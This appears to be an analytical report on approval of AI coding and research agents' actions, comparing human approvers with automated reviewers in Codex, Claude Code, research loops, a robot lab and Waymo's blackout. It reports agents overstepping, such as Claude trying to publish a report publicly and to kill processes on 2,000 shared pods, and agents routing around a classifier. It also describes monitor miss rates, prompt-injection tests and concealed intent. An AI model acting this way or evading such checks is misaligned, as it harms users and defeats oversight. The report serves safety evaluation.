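Wu and colleagues recently measured approval times in a different system. Their approver, a GPT-5.6 Luna model, judges every shell command (a text instruction to the operating system), not only those that cross a boundary. It took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, and 95% of its decisions took 6.4 seconds or less. If Auto-review took about as long, its 720 decisions would add about 38 minutes to the 28 hours that 10,000 ten-second actions take. A person who answered each request after ten minutes would add 120 hours.

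In Wu and colleagues' system, each command first runs in a sandbox that can restore the previous state. The approver sees what the command changed and keeps or reverses the changes. This adds about half a second to an allowed command. If each approval took roughly 3.7 seconds, 10,000 approvals would make the agent wait a little over ten hours. That would slow a long run by more than a third but would not stop it overnight, so strict approval of coding work looks feasible when a machine does the approving.

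The approver cost about two cents per task in that experiment, which seems small, but the cost can add up with heavy use. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a customer complained that Auto-review accounted for far more of the month's 12,092 model turns than the models the customer's team had selected. This is one customer's experience, and nobody in the discussion established the cause. An overly narrow sandbox could be responsible, since every routine request would trigger a review.

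### What the reviewer catches

OpenAI tested the reviewer on a sample of its own Codex sessions from March 2026. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. Counting the actions that never left the sandbox, 99.93% of all actions could proceed.

These figures measure how rarely the reviewer obstructs work. They are weak evidence about safety, because the users it agreed with may have been approving requests without reading them. If the reviewer refuses 0.9% of requests that users would accept, it will refuse six or seven of every 720 even when none is dangerous. The seven refusals in the snapshot may therefore have prevented anywhere from zero to seven accidents.

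OpenAI tested safety mainly on synthetic cases, because ordinary work inside the company contains few dangerous actions. One set covered overeager behaviour, in which an agent goes beyond what its user wanted by sending data somewhere, weakening security or doing something irreversible. The reviewer refused 90.3% of these cases. It refused 99.3% of the prompt-injection cases that involved running outside code, exposing secrets or uploading data. The rate fell to 90.2% when OpenAI added other categories, such as destructive deletions. The researchers attribute most of the extra misses to cases that were not serious enough to block, and report that humans often agreed.

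A miss rate of one in ten would be alarming if dangerous requests were common, but nobody has published how common they are in real Codex traffic. There is also no published figure for how many of the same requests a tired programmer would have stopped, so it is unclear whether the handover made the boundary safer or weaker.

The reviewer also doesn't check the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox. Wu and colleagues point out that, under default settings, most of the harms in their tests would never reach Codex's reviewer because they happen within the workspace. In one set of 682 tasks designed to tempt agents into harm, an agent with no approver caused the harm in 19.7% of tasks. Wu and colleagues' own approver cut that to 6.7%. Ordinary work would go wrong much less often, but an agent can still wreck a project without leaving the sandbox.

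OpenAI warns that Auto-review does not guarantee security or protect against a model that strategically hides its intent. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where there is no review. OpenAI recommends other monitoring for that risk, including of the model's written reasoning. Going back to human approval would not solve the problem, because the person would see the same harmless-looking request.

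## Claude Code: from asking a person each time to an automated check

Until August 2026, the default setting of Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, was close to strict approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent stopped before every file write and shell command to show a *permission prompt*, a message asking the user to allow or refuse that action. Anthropic acknowledged that users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away.

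Anthropic has since published detailed figures on how users responded to the prompts, and in August it began making an automated reviewer the default approver. The figures suggest how much protection strict approval still gives after a person has answered dozens of requests, though they come from a company evaluating its own product.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from the user's instruction until the agent stops.)

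Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and the people who reach 750 sessions may have been less cautious from the start. An interruption may stop the agent's next ten steps, but it usually comes too late to save a file the agent has just deleted, which requiring approval could have prevented.

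The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat as many new users arrived. The growth didn't jump when new models came out, so better models probably don't explain all of it. Users seem to have been letting the agent do more of what it could already do.

Anthropic also examined other companies' agents that run on its models. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. One explanation Anthropic offers is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Claude estimated these percentages and tended to overstate human involvement, so the true figures are probably lower.

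### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that many users were approving by reflex.

The approval rate is weak evidence that users get tired and stop paying attention. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9% of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved 99% of the requests that Codex sent it.

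Users' changes to their settings are more revealing. About 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules were as broad as the "python" rules at OpenAI.

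The 62% figure combines standing permissions with bypass mode, and Anthropic doesn't say how many users chose each. The 25% figure is clearer, because in those sessions the agent started work with no approver.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. These reports can't show how often bypass mode ends badly, because people rarely report sessions where nothing went wrong.

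Claude Code can describe what it intends to do before starting, and users rejected 39% of those plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. The gap suggests that people read plans, but it overstates the difference in attention, because users may reject a plan to change a design choice, while most individual commands give them no reason to object. The 39% figure also doesn't show that users would notice a dangerous step in a plan, and the plan may not mention the command that later does the damage.

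Plans do let users reject a whole approach, which is more useful than refusing one action. If someone refuses a single delete command, the agent may try to delete the same files another way. Rejecting the plan lets them rule out deletion altogether. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend that permission systems distinguish between these two kinds of refusal. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because users may approve out of fatigue.

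### How auto mode decides

In *auto mode*, an automated reviewer takes over most approvals. The March version worked as follows:

1. Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project folder, went ahead without review. So did actions covered by a user's narrow standing permissions.
2. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, went to a classifier, an AI model that allowed or blocked each action. A quick first stage answered yes or no and leaned towards blocking.
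3. If the first stage blocked an action, a second stage reasoned through the same information and made the final decision.
4. A blocked action went back to Claude with the reason, and Claude looked for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stopped and turned to the user.

The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's actions. Like the reviewing model in Chrome, it didn't receive web pages. It also didn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't use them to get an action approved. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project), and the agent tries to delete branches on a shared server. The classifier should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

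While auto mode is running, it ignores permissions as broad as the "python" rules. Switching to it therefore adds a check for people who relied on such rules or on bypass mode, while people who answered every prompt now have an automated check in place of their own approval.

In Anthropic's March tests, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work, down from 8.5% for the first stage alone. But they missed about nine (17%) of 52 real dangerous actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, up from 6.6% for the first stage alone. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

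Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action. Whether that matters much depends on how many people do.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

For its August announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode.

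The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

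Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason testers refused so few commands overall, because they approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early on. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. If people who click quickly got through more prompts, they would make up more of the later responses, which could explain some of the decline.

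The setting probably made the testers less careful than they would be at work. They had no project of their own to lose, and they may have seen the prompts as obstacles to finishing a task.

The 89% is also hard to interpret because a reviewer that blocked every command would score 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode or the testers refused in this study. The 0.4% from March suggests that auto mode wasn't blocking everything, though that figure comes from different work and an earlier version. "Clearly dangerous" commands may also be easier for a classifier to catch than the ambiguous cases it missed in March.

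To match auto mode, people working on their own code would have to catch dangerous commands six and a half times as often as the testers did. The difference in setting could plausibly explain some of that gap, but probably not all.

### Do people do better in other studies?

No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment. Two independent studies tested human approval in other settings, and people did considerably better.

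In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers reviewed an agent's requests in office tasks such as sending documents. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. The volunteers stopped 45% of those when they saw an ordinary prompt, and 76% when they saw a display of the user's original restriction, the exact action and its combined effect with earlier steps.

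Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

| Study | Unwanted requests | Share that people stopped |
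|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 1 in a session of coding prompts | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest display | 6 of 12 | 76% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The results most likely differ because of how often people met something worth refusing. In the two independent studies, every second or third request was worth refusing, and reviewing requests was the participants' whole job. Anthropic's testers were doing other work and met one dangerous command each, which is closer to everyday coding. But the studies also differed in their participants and tasks, so they can't show how much of the gap is due to the rarity of dangerous requests.

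Some of the unwanted actions in Yan's study were ones a user might welcome. When the agent asked to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested, 30 of 34 people who were reviewing every action said yes. Unlike approving a destructive command, approving this call isn't a failure to notice danger.

In another of Yan's groups, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven unwanted actions, and participants approved 46% of the unwanted ones. If the model had refused all ten, it would have stopped every unwanted action, but also three that the task required. A third group wrote rules in advance and chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions the system asked them about.

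Careful approval takes time. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33.2 seconds with the fullest display. Someone who gets 100 requests a day would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27. The slower reviewers still let through about a quarter of the forbidden requests, and they refused 14% of the harmless ones.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents, conducted in August and September. 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Knowing the risks didn't seem to make people more careful. The share was 70% among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who weren't.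 More active users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

### Harm and output in real use

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It found harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

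This avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but flagged sessions aren't a random sample. Suppose 24 of every 100,000 sessions in each mode cause serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 24. If they also flag many harmless auto mode sessions, for instance because the classifier blocked something, they might flag 1,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions but only 380 of every 100,000 manual ones. The share of flagged sessions that caused serious harm would then be 2.4% for auto mode and 6.3% for manual approval, even though the two modes were equally safe.

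Nothing suggests that this happened, and the bias could also make auto mode look worse than it is, because people who chose it may have given it longer and riskier jobs. The comparison is encouraging for auto mode, but it doesn't establish that auto mode halves the rate of harm across all sessions.

Anthropic also reports that, among the Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). Less waiting could plausibly account for an increase of that size. In the worked example of two hours' work and 60 requests, removing an average wait of 30 seconds per request would raise the agent's output by 25%.

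But developers chose whether to switch to auto mode, and those who are keen on agents will probably both switch and submit more code. Anthropic doesn't report comparing the same people before and after they switched, or assigning anyone to a mode at random. Some may also have switched from bypass mode, where they already didn't have to wait for approval.

### How well the classifier holds up

The first independent test of auto mode found much worse results than Anthropic's own test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks that were deliberately vague about what the agent could touch or how much damage it might do. Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier did not check. For example, when the agent lacked the usual tool for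 a cleanup job, it sometimes got the same result by editing a file directly. Among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it still missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

Ji and colleagues stress that their tasks differ from ordinary work, so the 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They also tested the version available in early April. Anthropic later hired the safety company Apollo Research to attack auto mode and then strengthened the classifier, cutting its miss rate on Apollo's attacks from 12% to 7%. Those attacks differed from the ambiguous tasks Ji and colleagues used, so they don't show whether that weakness remains.

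Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the same models in bypass mode, so nearly all of the protection in that test came from the models rather than the approval step.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's announcement, accepts that constant prompts don't keep people safe. But Willison points to the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode allowed in the tester study, and wants more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. One worry is an outside software package with instructions for the agent to download "model files" before running its tests, when the download is really a program that steals data. A classifier might mistake the command for an ordinary part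 of the job, and a tired user would probably approve it too. Willison would prefer to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm.

These weaknesses don't mean that the average user would be a better approver than auto mode. To be better, users would have to catch the ambiguous cases that the classifier misses, and nobody has tested people on the tasks that Ji and colleagues used.

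### What a person's approval adds

The tester study allows a rough estimate of how much human approval time it takes to stop one dangerous command. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A quick approval takes eight seconds, about the average in Yan's study, and catches 13.6% of dangerous commands. A careful one takes 33 seconds and catches 76%, as with Hossain and colleagues' fullest display. If auto mode checks requests first, a quick approver catches only six more dangerous commands in every 1,053, as in the tester study, while a careful one is assumed to catch 76% of the dangerous commands that auto mode allows.

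| Arrangement | Human time per extra dangerous command stopped |
|---|---|
| Quick approval, no other check | 16 hours |
| Quick approval on top of auto mode | 390 hours |
| Careful approval on top of auto mode | 110 hours |

If dangerous requests are ten times rarer, every figure is ten times higher. The last row is probably too low, because people may also find it harder to spot the commands that get past the classifier. At the 5% catch rate testers had fallen to after 50 prompts, the 16 hours would become about 44.

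Once an automated reviewer is in place, a person's approval adds a little safety on routine work for a lot of effort. Strict approval requires that effort for every side effect.

Asking for approval of every action can even reduce protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* finds that safety is highest when a system refers only some actions to a person, because reviewing routine requests leaves less attention for dangerous ones. The testers' figures can illustrate this. Suppose a developer receives 200 requests in a day, one of them dangerous, and catches 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. The chance of stopping the dangerous one is 8%. If a filter passes on only 20 requests, with a 90% chance of including the dangerous one, the chance of stopping it rises to 15%, even though the filter sometimes lets it through without review.

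An organisation can check whether its approvers are still paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends giving them deliberately wrong proposals and blocking any they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. If approvals are a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than its settings indicate.

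Auto mode also shifts more of the human checking to finished work, where people can miss faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. The participants readily noticed failures that produced a visible error. When the code was wrong but passed the available checks, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident.

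Anthropic opposes rules that would require human approval of every action, because it says they create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It doesn't argue for removing people altogether, and it still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its opposition to blanket approval rules suits its commercial interests, but the evidence on routine coding mostly supports it. The estimate above also supports reviewing high-stakes changes, since a company that loses a production database can easily lose more than 110 hours of work.

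Some users already make this distinction. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro who uses auto mode for all his own coding, often in three or four sessions at once. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he goes back to checking each action.

Anthropic said it changed the default because of users' habits and its own safety tests, though competition may also have played a part. The change began on 14 August for most individual and team plans. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. A few uses still started with manual approval, including a configuration for health data and sessions that another program launches.

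Users can still choose manual approval for risky work, but they may not review actions as closely as Anthropic's advice assumes. In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

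## Tests, experiments and overnight research

When a coding agent renames a function throughout a project, a person can read the list of files and approve the whole job at once. In exploratory work, each result determines the next change, so there is no list or useful plan to approve in advance. The agent therefore has to ask for approval at every step and wait the full delay each time.

### A click before the tests

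GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code, has a coding agent called Copilot that proposes changes as pull requests. Many projects on the site have workflows, which automatically build the code and test each proposed change. When Copilot proposed a change, these workflows didn't start until a person clicked "Approve and run workflows".

According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, these workflows need approval because they may have access to secrets and to permissions over the repository, the project's store of code. GitHub therefore treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project. But it acknowledges that requiring approval slows down feedback on whether the tests pass, and in March 2026 it let administrators turn the requirement off.

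Suppose Copilot needs four attempts to pass a ten-minute workflow, and a developer checks once an hour to start the next run. The fourth result arrives 3 hours 10 minutes after the first run starts. If each run started without waiting for the developer, the fourth result would arrive after about 40 minutes, plus the time Copilot spends on its corrections.

According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026), Copilot still runs the project's tests itself, in its own temporary environment, and tries to fix any problems before it asks for review. The button holds up only the repository's workflows, which may include checks that Copilot can't run in that environment.

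By default, someone must approve workflows before they run on code written by Copilot, and only an administrator can turn this requirement off. GitHub said it allows this because some users want to iterate more quickly. Turning approval off removes a check without replacing it, and GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. Copilot's security scans still examine the code, but GitHub doesn't say the code must pass them before the workflows run.

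### What an agent loses without the last result

If an agent could request 200 experiments at once and do nearly as well as by requesting them one at a time, it would have to wait for approval only once. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a relevant test. Agents edited a program that trains a small language model, submitted it for a run of up to ten minutes on eight AI chips, and received a score. Normally each agent could read a record of earlier trials, with the changes, the scores and the reasons for any failures. In a comparison run, the agents saw the current best score but no record of what others had tried.

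| Over 200 trials | With the record | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements found | 16 | 3 |
| Reduction in the model's error score | 0.73% | 0.33% |
| Trials that hit the time limit for evaluation | 19.0% | 61.5% |

The agents without the record found nothing new in their last 125 trials. The best program was already close to the time limit, and without the record they kept proposing changes that pushed it over. There was only one run of each kind, so chance may explain some of the difference. The agents without the record still made nearly half as much progress as those with it, so a batch of experiments chosen in advance wouldn't be worthless. But the person choosing that batch would have even less information, because they wouldn't know the current best score either.

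In another of Ning and colleagues' tasks, the aim was to train the best language model possible in a fixed time. In trial 7, an agent found a faster way to do one of the model's main calculations. Trial 20 used the time saved to train on more text, which produced the largest gain of the run. Nobody could sensibly have asked for permission to run trial 20 before seeing the result of trial 7.

Older automated search methods, known as AutoML, usually choose among options that people have listed beforehand, so a person can approve the whole list. Critics said that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had merely rediscovered AutoML with his research loop, autoresearch. Karpathy replied that its agent writes arbitrary code and learns from previous experiments. Those abilities make the agent more useful but its experiments harder to approve in advance.

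Trials can run in parallel, though. In Ning and colleagues' experiments, ten agents sharing one record completed 18.15 trials an hour, against 2.26 for a single agent. If one agent is waiting for approval, the other nine can carry on. A slow answer therefore does less harm, but the approver has more requests to handle. At three minutes per request, an approver would be busy for 54 minutes of every hour, and the longest run, of 900 trials, would take about 50 hours at that rate.

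Most of that attention would go to experiments that did not improve on the best result so far. In the three main runs, only 45 of the 1,197 trials did. Together, those 45 cut the error score on the first task by 0.81%, raised a language model's benchmark score by 38.7%, and cut the training time of an image classifier by 4.59%. Once the runs had started, nobody chose an experiment or repaired a failed one.

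Research teams build such loops partly because their time is scarce. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes a shortage of human researchers at Anthropic as the main limit on alignment research. Their agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. If a researcher had to approve every experiment, the shortage would limit the agents too.

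### One hundred trials overnight

Autoresearch gives a realistic basis for estimating the wait. The agent edits a program that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model has improved. Otherwise it restores the old version and tries something else. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which also made a larger model train 11% faster. VentureBeat describes another run of 126 experiments in one night.

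Suppose a researcher starts a run of 100 five-minute trials at 10 p.m. on a Sunday, and each trial depends on the one before. The table is based on one approval request per trial and excludes the agent's thinking time.

| Approval before each trial | Total time | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 h 20 min | Monday, 6:20 a.m. |
| A reviewing model that takes 3.7 seconds | 8 h 26 min | Monday, 6:26 a.m. |
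| A person who takes 15 minutes, day or night | 33 h 20 min | Tuesday, 7:20 a.m. |
| A person who takes 15 minutes, 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. only | 108 h 20 min | Friday, 10:20 a.m. |

When a person has to approve each trial, a trial takes 20 minutes instead of five, so only 24 fit into an eight-hour day. Strict approval could well be slower, because the agent also edits a file before each trial and often has to undo the edit afterwards. If each edit and undo also needed approval, the time spent waiting would double or triple.

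The wait for each approval matters less when experiments are longer. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a single agent that spent about ten weeks designing an image-recognition model, one experiment at a time. It tested roughly 100 ideas, and the median run took two and a half hours. A 15-minute approval would add only 10% to a run of that length, but limiting approvals to working hours would delay the work far more. Three such runs fit into a day if the approver goes home at five, compared with eight or nine if somebody always answers within 15 minutes. One hundred runs would take nearly seven weeks of weekdays with the first arrangement and 11 and a half days with the second.

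Safdar and Saadeldin list every human intervention in the project. The researchers set the question and the budget, gave the agent new tools, moved it to harder datasets and eventually ended the project, but they made no decisions about particular experiments.

Those few decisions seem to have mattered a lot. During one stretch of the first phase, only six of 29 ideas improved the model, by an average of 0.17 percentage points. The agent kept proposing similar adjustments without detecting that it was stuck. The researchers then gave it access to published papers and allowed larger code changes. The share of ideas that changed the code, not just its settings, rose from 5% to 76%, and the model's best accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%. The researchers changed several things at once in a single run, so the results can't show which change helped.

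Approving each experiment probably wouldn't have achieved the same thing, because each of the 29 proposals looked plausible and it was apparent only from the series that the agent was stuck. A person who reviewed the record about every 20 experiments would have had a better chance of noticing, and the agent would have waited for a reviewer perhaps five times instead of 100.

### Nuro's overnight agents

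Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses similar loops in commercial work. Its agents study cases that the driving software missed in tests, propose a change, run experiments and continue from the results. Anthropic quotes a Nuro engineer whose agent ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three pull requests waiting in the morning. People review the pull requests once they are finished.

Anthropic doesn't say how many experiments the agent ran or how much the software improved. The account is also a customer story about Anthropic's own product. It is decent evidence that engineers leave agents running all night, but we can't learn much from it about how good the results are.

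Before Nuro adopted auto mode, the same engineer had built a substitute in which a small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack. That may work well during the day. But if one action in ten needs a person's approval, and these actions come at random, an agent has only a 12% chance of getting through its first 20 actions without stopping.

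The engineer built the automated substitute for human approval because colleagues hated approving every action, and the company considered it too dangerous, on security and legal grounds, to skip the checks altogether. The engineer now says that "only auto mode enables this kind of workload". This overstates the case, because an agent in bypass mode would also run all night.

### Robots that run experiments in rounds

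Approval is much easier to fit into a laboratory where experiments are slow and run side by side. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the model GPT-5 to a laboratory run by robots. They wanted to make a protein more cheaply without living cells, using a mixture of cell extract, DNA and other chemicals. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and the robots prepared them, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured how much protein each mixture had made. GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

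*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) reports six rounds of experiments in six months. Its round-by-round account lists 480 plates, each holding dozens of mixtures, and 29,527 different mixtures, but elsewhere it gives more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures. The cost fell to $422 per gram of protein, 40% below the previous best published figure of $698.

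Only part of the improvement came from GPT-5. Performance jumped in the third round of results-based redesign, but before that round the staff had improved the DNA and the cell extract, and had given GPT-5 internet access and the paper that described the previous best mixture.

Each round depended on the last, but the plates within a round were independent. If a scientist had taken a full day to approve each round, the project would have lost six days in six months. Spending 15 minutes reading each plate design would have taken 120 hours, or three working weeks. That is a lot of work, but it wouldn't have made the project impractical.

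The team instead used a program with fixed rules to check each plate design. It rejected designs with the wrong layout, unavailable chemicals or forbidden volumes, so the team requested twice as many as it needed. Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental flaws. In one, the mixtures exceeded the permitted volume. In the other, a unit conversion error left every mixture with only two sugars. Each error wasted a plate, and the team tightened the rules after the first.

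In the experiments described in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), people wrote the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded the chemicals, and decided which of GPT-5's suggested chemicals to buy. The paper acknowledges that the work still needed human oversight for handling chemicals and improving procedures.

### Moving approval to the edge

A defender of approval could argue that these delays are real but avoidable. Exploration needs little effect on the outside world, so an agent could experiment freely in a sandbox with a fixed budget. People would approve the budget before the run, any physical hazard before it arises, and the results before anyone publishes or uses them.

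The published loops already work much like this. The task instructions in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) allow an autoresearch agent to edit one file, but forbid it to install new software or change the code that calculates its score. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a similar loop for medical AI. Its instructions forbid the agent to pause and ask whether to continue, but they also cap the number of trials and require the agent to kill any run that goes more than ten minutes over its time budget.

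A budget can replace many approvals. In Ning and colleagues' first task, each trial could use eight chips for at most ten minutes of training and ten of evaluation, so the 900 trials could use no more than 2,400 chip-hours. Somebody could approve that total once, before the run, instead of approving each trial separately.

The arrangement also depends on a reliable score. If the agent can edit the test, it may raise its score without improving the program, and a person who sees only the final result could easily miss this. Ning and colleagues therefore kept the scoring code outside the agents' control. On the image-classifier task, a separate script did the timing, so a program couldn't report a false speed.

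In an incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. A rule that a person must approve any release would also have stopped the attempt, without interrupting the work that produced the report.

Researchers often share the machines they experiment on. In another incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A spending limit would not have stopped them because they cost almost nothing, and approval of the final results would have come too late. The agent needed either its own cluster or a check on each command that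 could affect other people's jobs.

GitHub's workflows have the same weakness when they have access to secrets. A test that is harmless in Copilot's temporary environment may be able to change the repository when it runs as a workflow. A project can reduce the risk by giving its test workflows no secrets and very few permissions. It can then let them start automatically and require approval only for workflows that need more access.

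Some experiments are dangerous in themselves. The Ginkgo project used a standard protein for laboratory tests. If the robots had been mixing chemicals that can react violently, a design could have passed every check on volume and stock and still started a fire. A person would have had to approve the mixtures beforehand, or at least the limits within which GPT-5 could choose them. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model's ability to improve laboratory procedures may have implications for biosecurity, and checking that a robot can carry out a design doesn't address that risk.

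Approving each hazardous experiment is practical when the experiments are slow. A 15-minute approval adds about 1% to the time of a 20-hour incubation. Approval is harder to accommodate when hazardous experiments are fast. For example, an agent might tune a live payment system through 100 one-minute trials, each based on the result of the last, where a bad setting would harm customers. Without approvals, the trials take 1 hour 40 minutes. With a 15-minute approval before each one, they take 26 hours 40 minutes.

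The payment company could run the early trials on a copy of the system, then let the agent make small changes that affect only a few customers. That would avoid most of the waiting, provided the copy behaves like the real system and somebody knows in advance which changes are small enough to be safe, but in exploratory work people sometimes run the experiment to find that out.

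## Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

A driverless car that waits for approval at a junction also holds up the traffic behind it. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Driverless taxis run by Alphabet's Waymo stopped at dark traffic lights and sent requests to remote staff for permission to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that staff were late to respond, and the stopped cars added to the traffic jams.

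Waymo's arrangement was much looser than strict approval. The cars steer and brake on their own, and they treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Occasionally, a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross and waits for an answer. The workers don't drive the car, and its software can reject their advice. But when the car won't move until a worker answers, the worker is acting as an approver for that one action.

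### From noon to six o'clock

Waymo (2026) gave the fullest timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed down. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park the cars or bring them in.

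Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, for a total of at least 53 hours. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. But the total also excludes stops shorter than two minutes, such as a 90-second wait for an answer.

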